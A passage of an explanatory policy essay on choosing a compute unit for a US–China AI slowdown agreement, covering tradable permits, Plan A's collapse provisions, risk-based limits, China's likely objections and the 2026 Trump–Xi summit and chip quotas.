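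Tradable permits would reduce the effect of a biased unit, because a party that needed more permits could buy them. They would not remove the bias, since the first allocation determines who pays whom. If each side's permits grew at the same rate, a country that started with five times the other's compute would still hold permits for five times as much ten years later. Permits issued per chip would also favour the strongest chips, for the same reason that export quotas favoured better cars.

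Plan A also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. Kokotajlo worries that a race restarted after years of growth would run on 10 or 100 times as much compute, so he wants both sides to lose the data centres they built after signing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or both could build in third countries, where destroying a data centre would be less likely to start a war. For instance, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

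This makes the signing date part of the counting rule. If the agreement collapsed, only chips installed before that date would survive, so both countries would return to roughly their starting balance, which Kokotajlo presents as the aim. China could lose years of progress in catching up on hardware at once.

Lifland and colleagues, who also work on Plan A, propose domestic rules that they think could also work in an international agreement. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The rule they consider best in principle measures risk instead of compute. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, which might have to stay below 1% per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would pose a total risk of about 11%.

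Unlike any hardware unit, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing safer methods even if they needed ten times the compute. But assessors would have to estimate risk, which nobody can measure directly. Lifland and colleagues concede that this leaves the rule more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government. The problem would be worse between two rival states, because each would suspect the other's assessors.

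### Would China accept second place?

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They wrote in an earlier Lawfare essay that this position matters so much because the country in second place could face annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

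If they are right, no choice of unit can make a treaty that preserves the present balance acceptable. An equal ceiling would satisfy China, but a country with five times as much compute would have to give up 80% of it to match the other. Converging ceilings are a possible compromise. If the leader's compute stays fixed, the other party would reach equality in ten years by growing its compute 17.5% a year, or in five years by growing it 38% a year. The leader would have to trust the other party not to leave the treaty as soon as it caught up.

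But equal hardware may not be necessary. The AI Futures Project expects public research to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leading models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese researchers have been highly inventive with far less computing power. China might therefore accept less hardware if its models could still reach the frontier. It would be less likely to accept less if running large numbers of AI agents mattered as much as having the best model, because running that many agents takes many chips.

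Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of what a lead is for. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, and that this lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Fist and colleagues also want a larger American lead, partly for leverage in negotiations. Goldstein and Salib want leverage too, so the main disagreement is over what China gets in the final agreement. Pressure may bring China to negotiate, but Goldstein and Salib argue that it will not sign a treaty that makes the American lead permanent.

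Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 fit that argument. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused some countries of using national security as a pretext for restricting others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language report based on the Washington Post. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes a Chinese telecoms analyst who expected each company to want the others to slow down while it kept going. Sputnik is Russian state media relaying a Chinese state newspaper, so the quote is evidence of Beijing's public position but not of what it would accept in private.

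The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives a more practical reason for China to refuse. China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would take effect just as its advantages become clearer. A power cap would restrict the input that China can expand most easily and favour American chips, which do more work per watt. A TPP cap would let China use its electricity to make up for less efficient chips.

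The arms-control model may not appeal to Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls mentioning American–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart there, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

Some Americans would avoid the problem by acting alone. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could set the pace by itself, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The unit in a domestic rule would have to be fair among companies but not yet between countries. If China later joined, though, it would have to accept a unit that Americans had chosen for their own hardware.

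Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in what it hopes for from world leaders. Friedman's deeper objection is that inspections can show whether a state is complying, but not why it should keep complying as technology and relative power change. A revision clause partly answers this objection, because it gives a dissatisfied party something to try before leaving the agreement.

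### What officials have counted so far

Governments have not come close to negotiating a unit. Before President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither seemed interested in slowing down. According to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), the executive who had proposed a slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit might be unachievable. The Brussels Times reported that at the summit the two presidents extended their trade truce by two months, agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies and planned another meeting in China. The article does not mention a compute cap or a unit for one.

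The two governments have also used chip counts elsewhere. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a newsletter citing Reuters, says that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Officials thus seem to have applied the limit they were considering in March through individual approvals. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Beijing told its companies to pause their orders, so a threat to cut off the quota would be weak.

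Memory may give Washington more leverage. Tech Trenches reports that Beijing has asked for relief from the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip makers still struggle to obtain. The choice of unit would matter for a memory quota too. If the quota counted stacks, the components this memory comes in, Chinese buyers would choose the largest and fastest ones.
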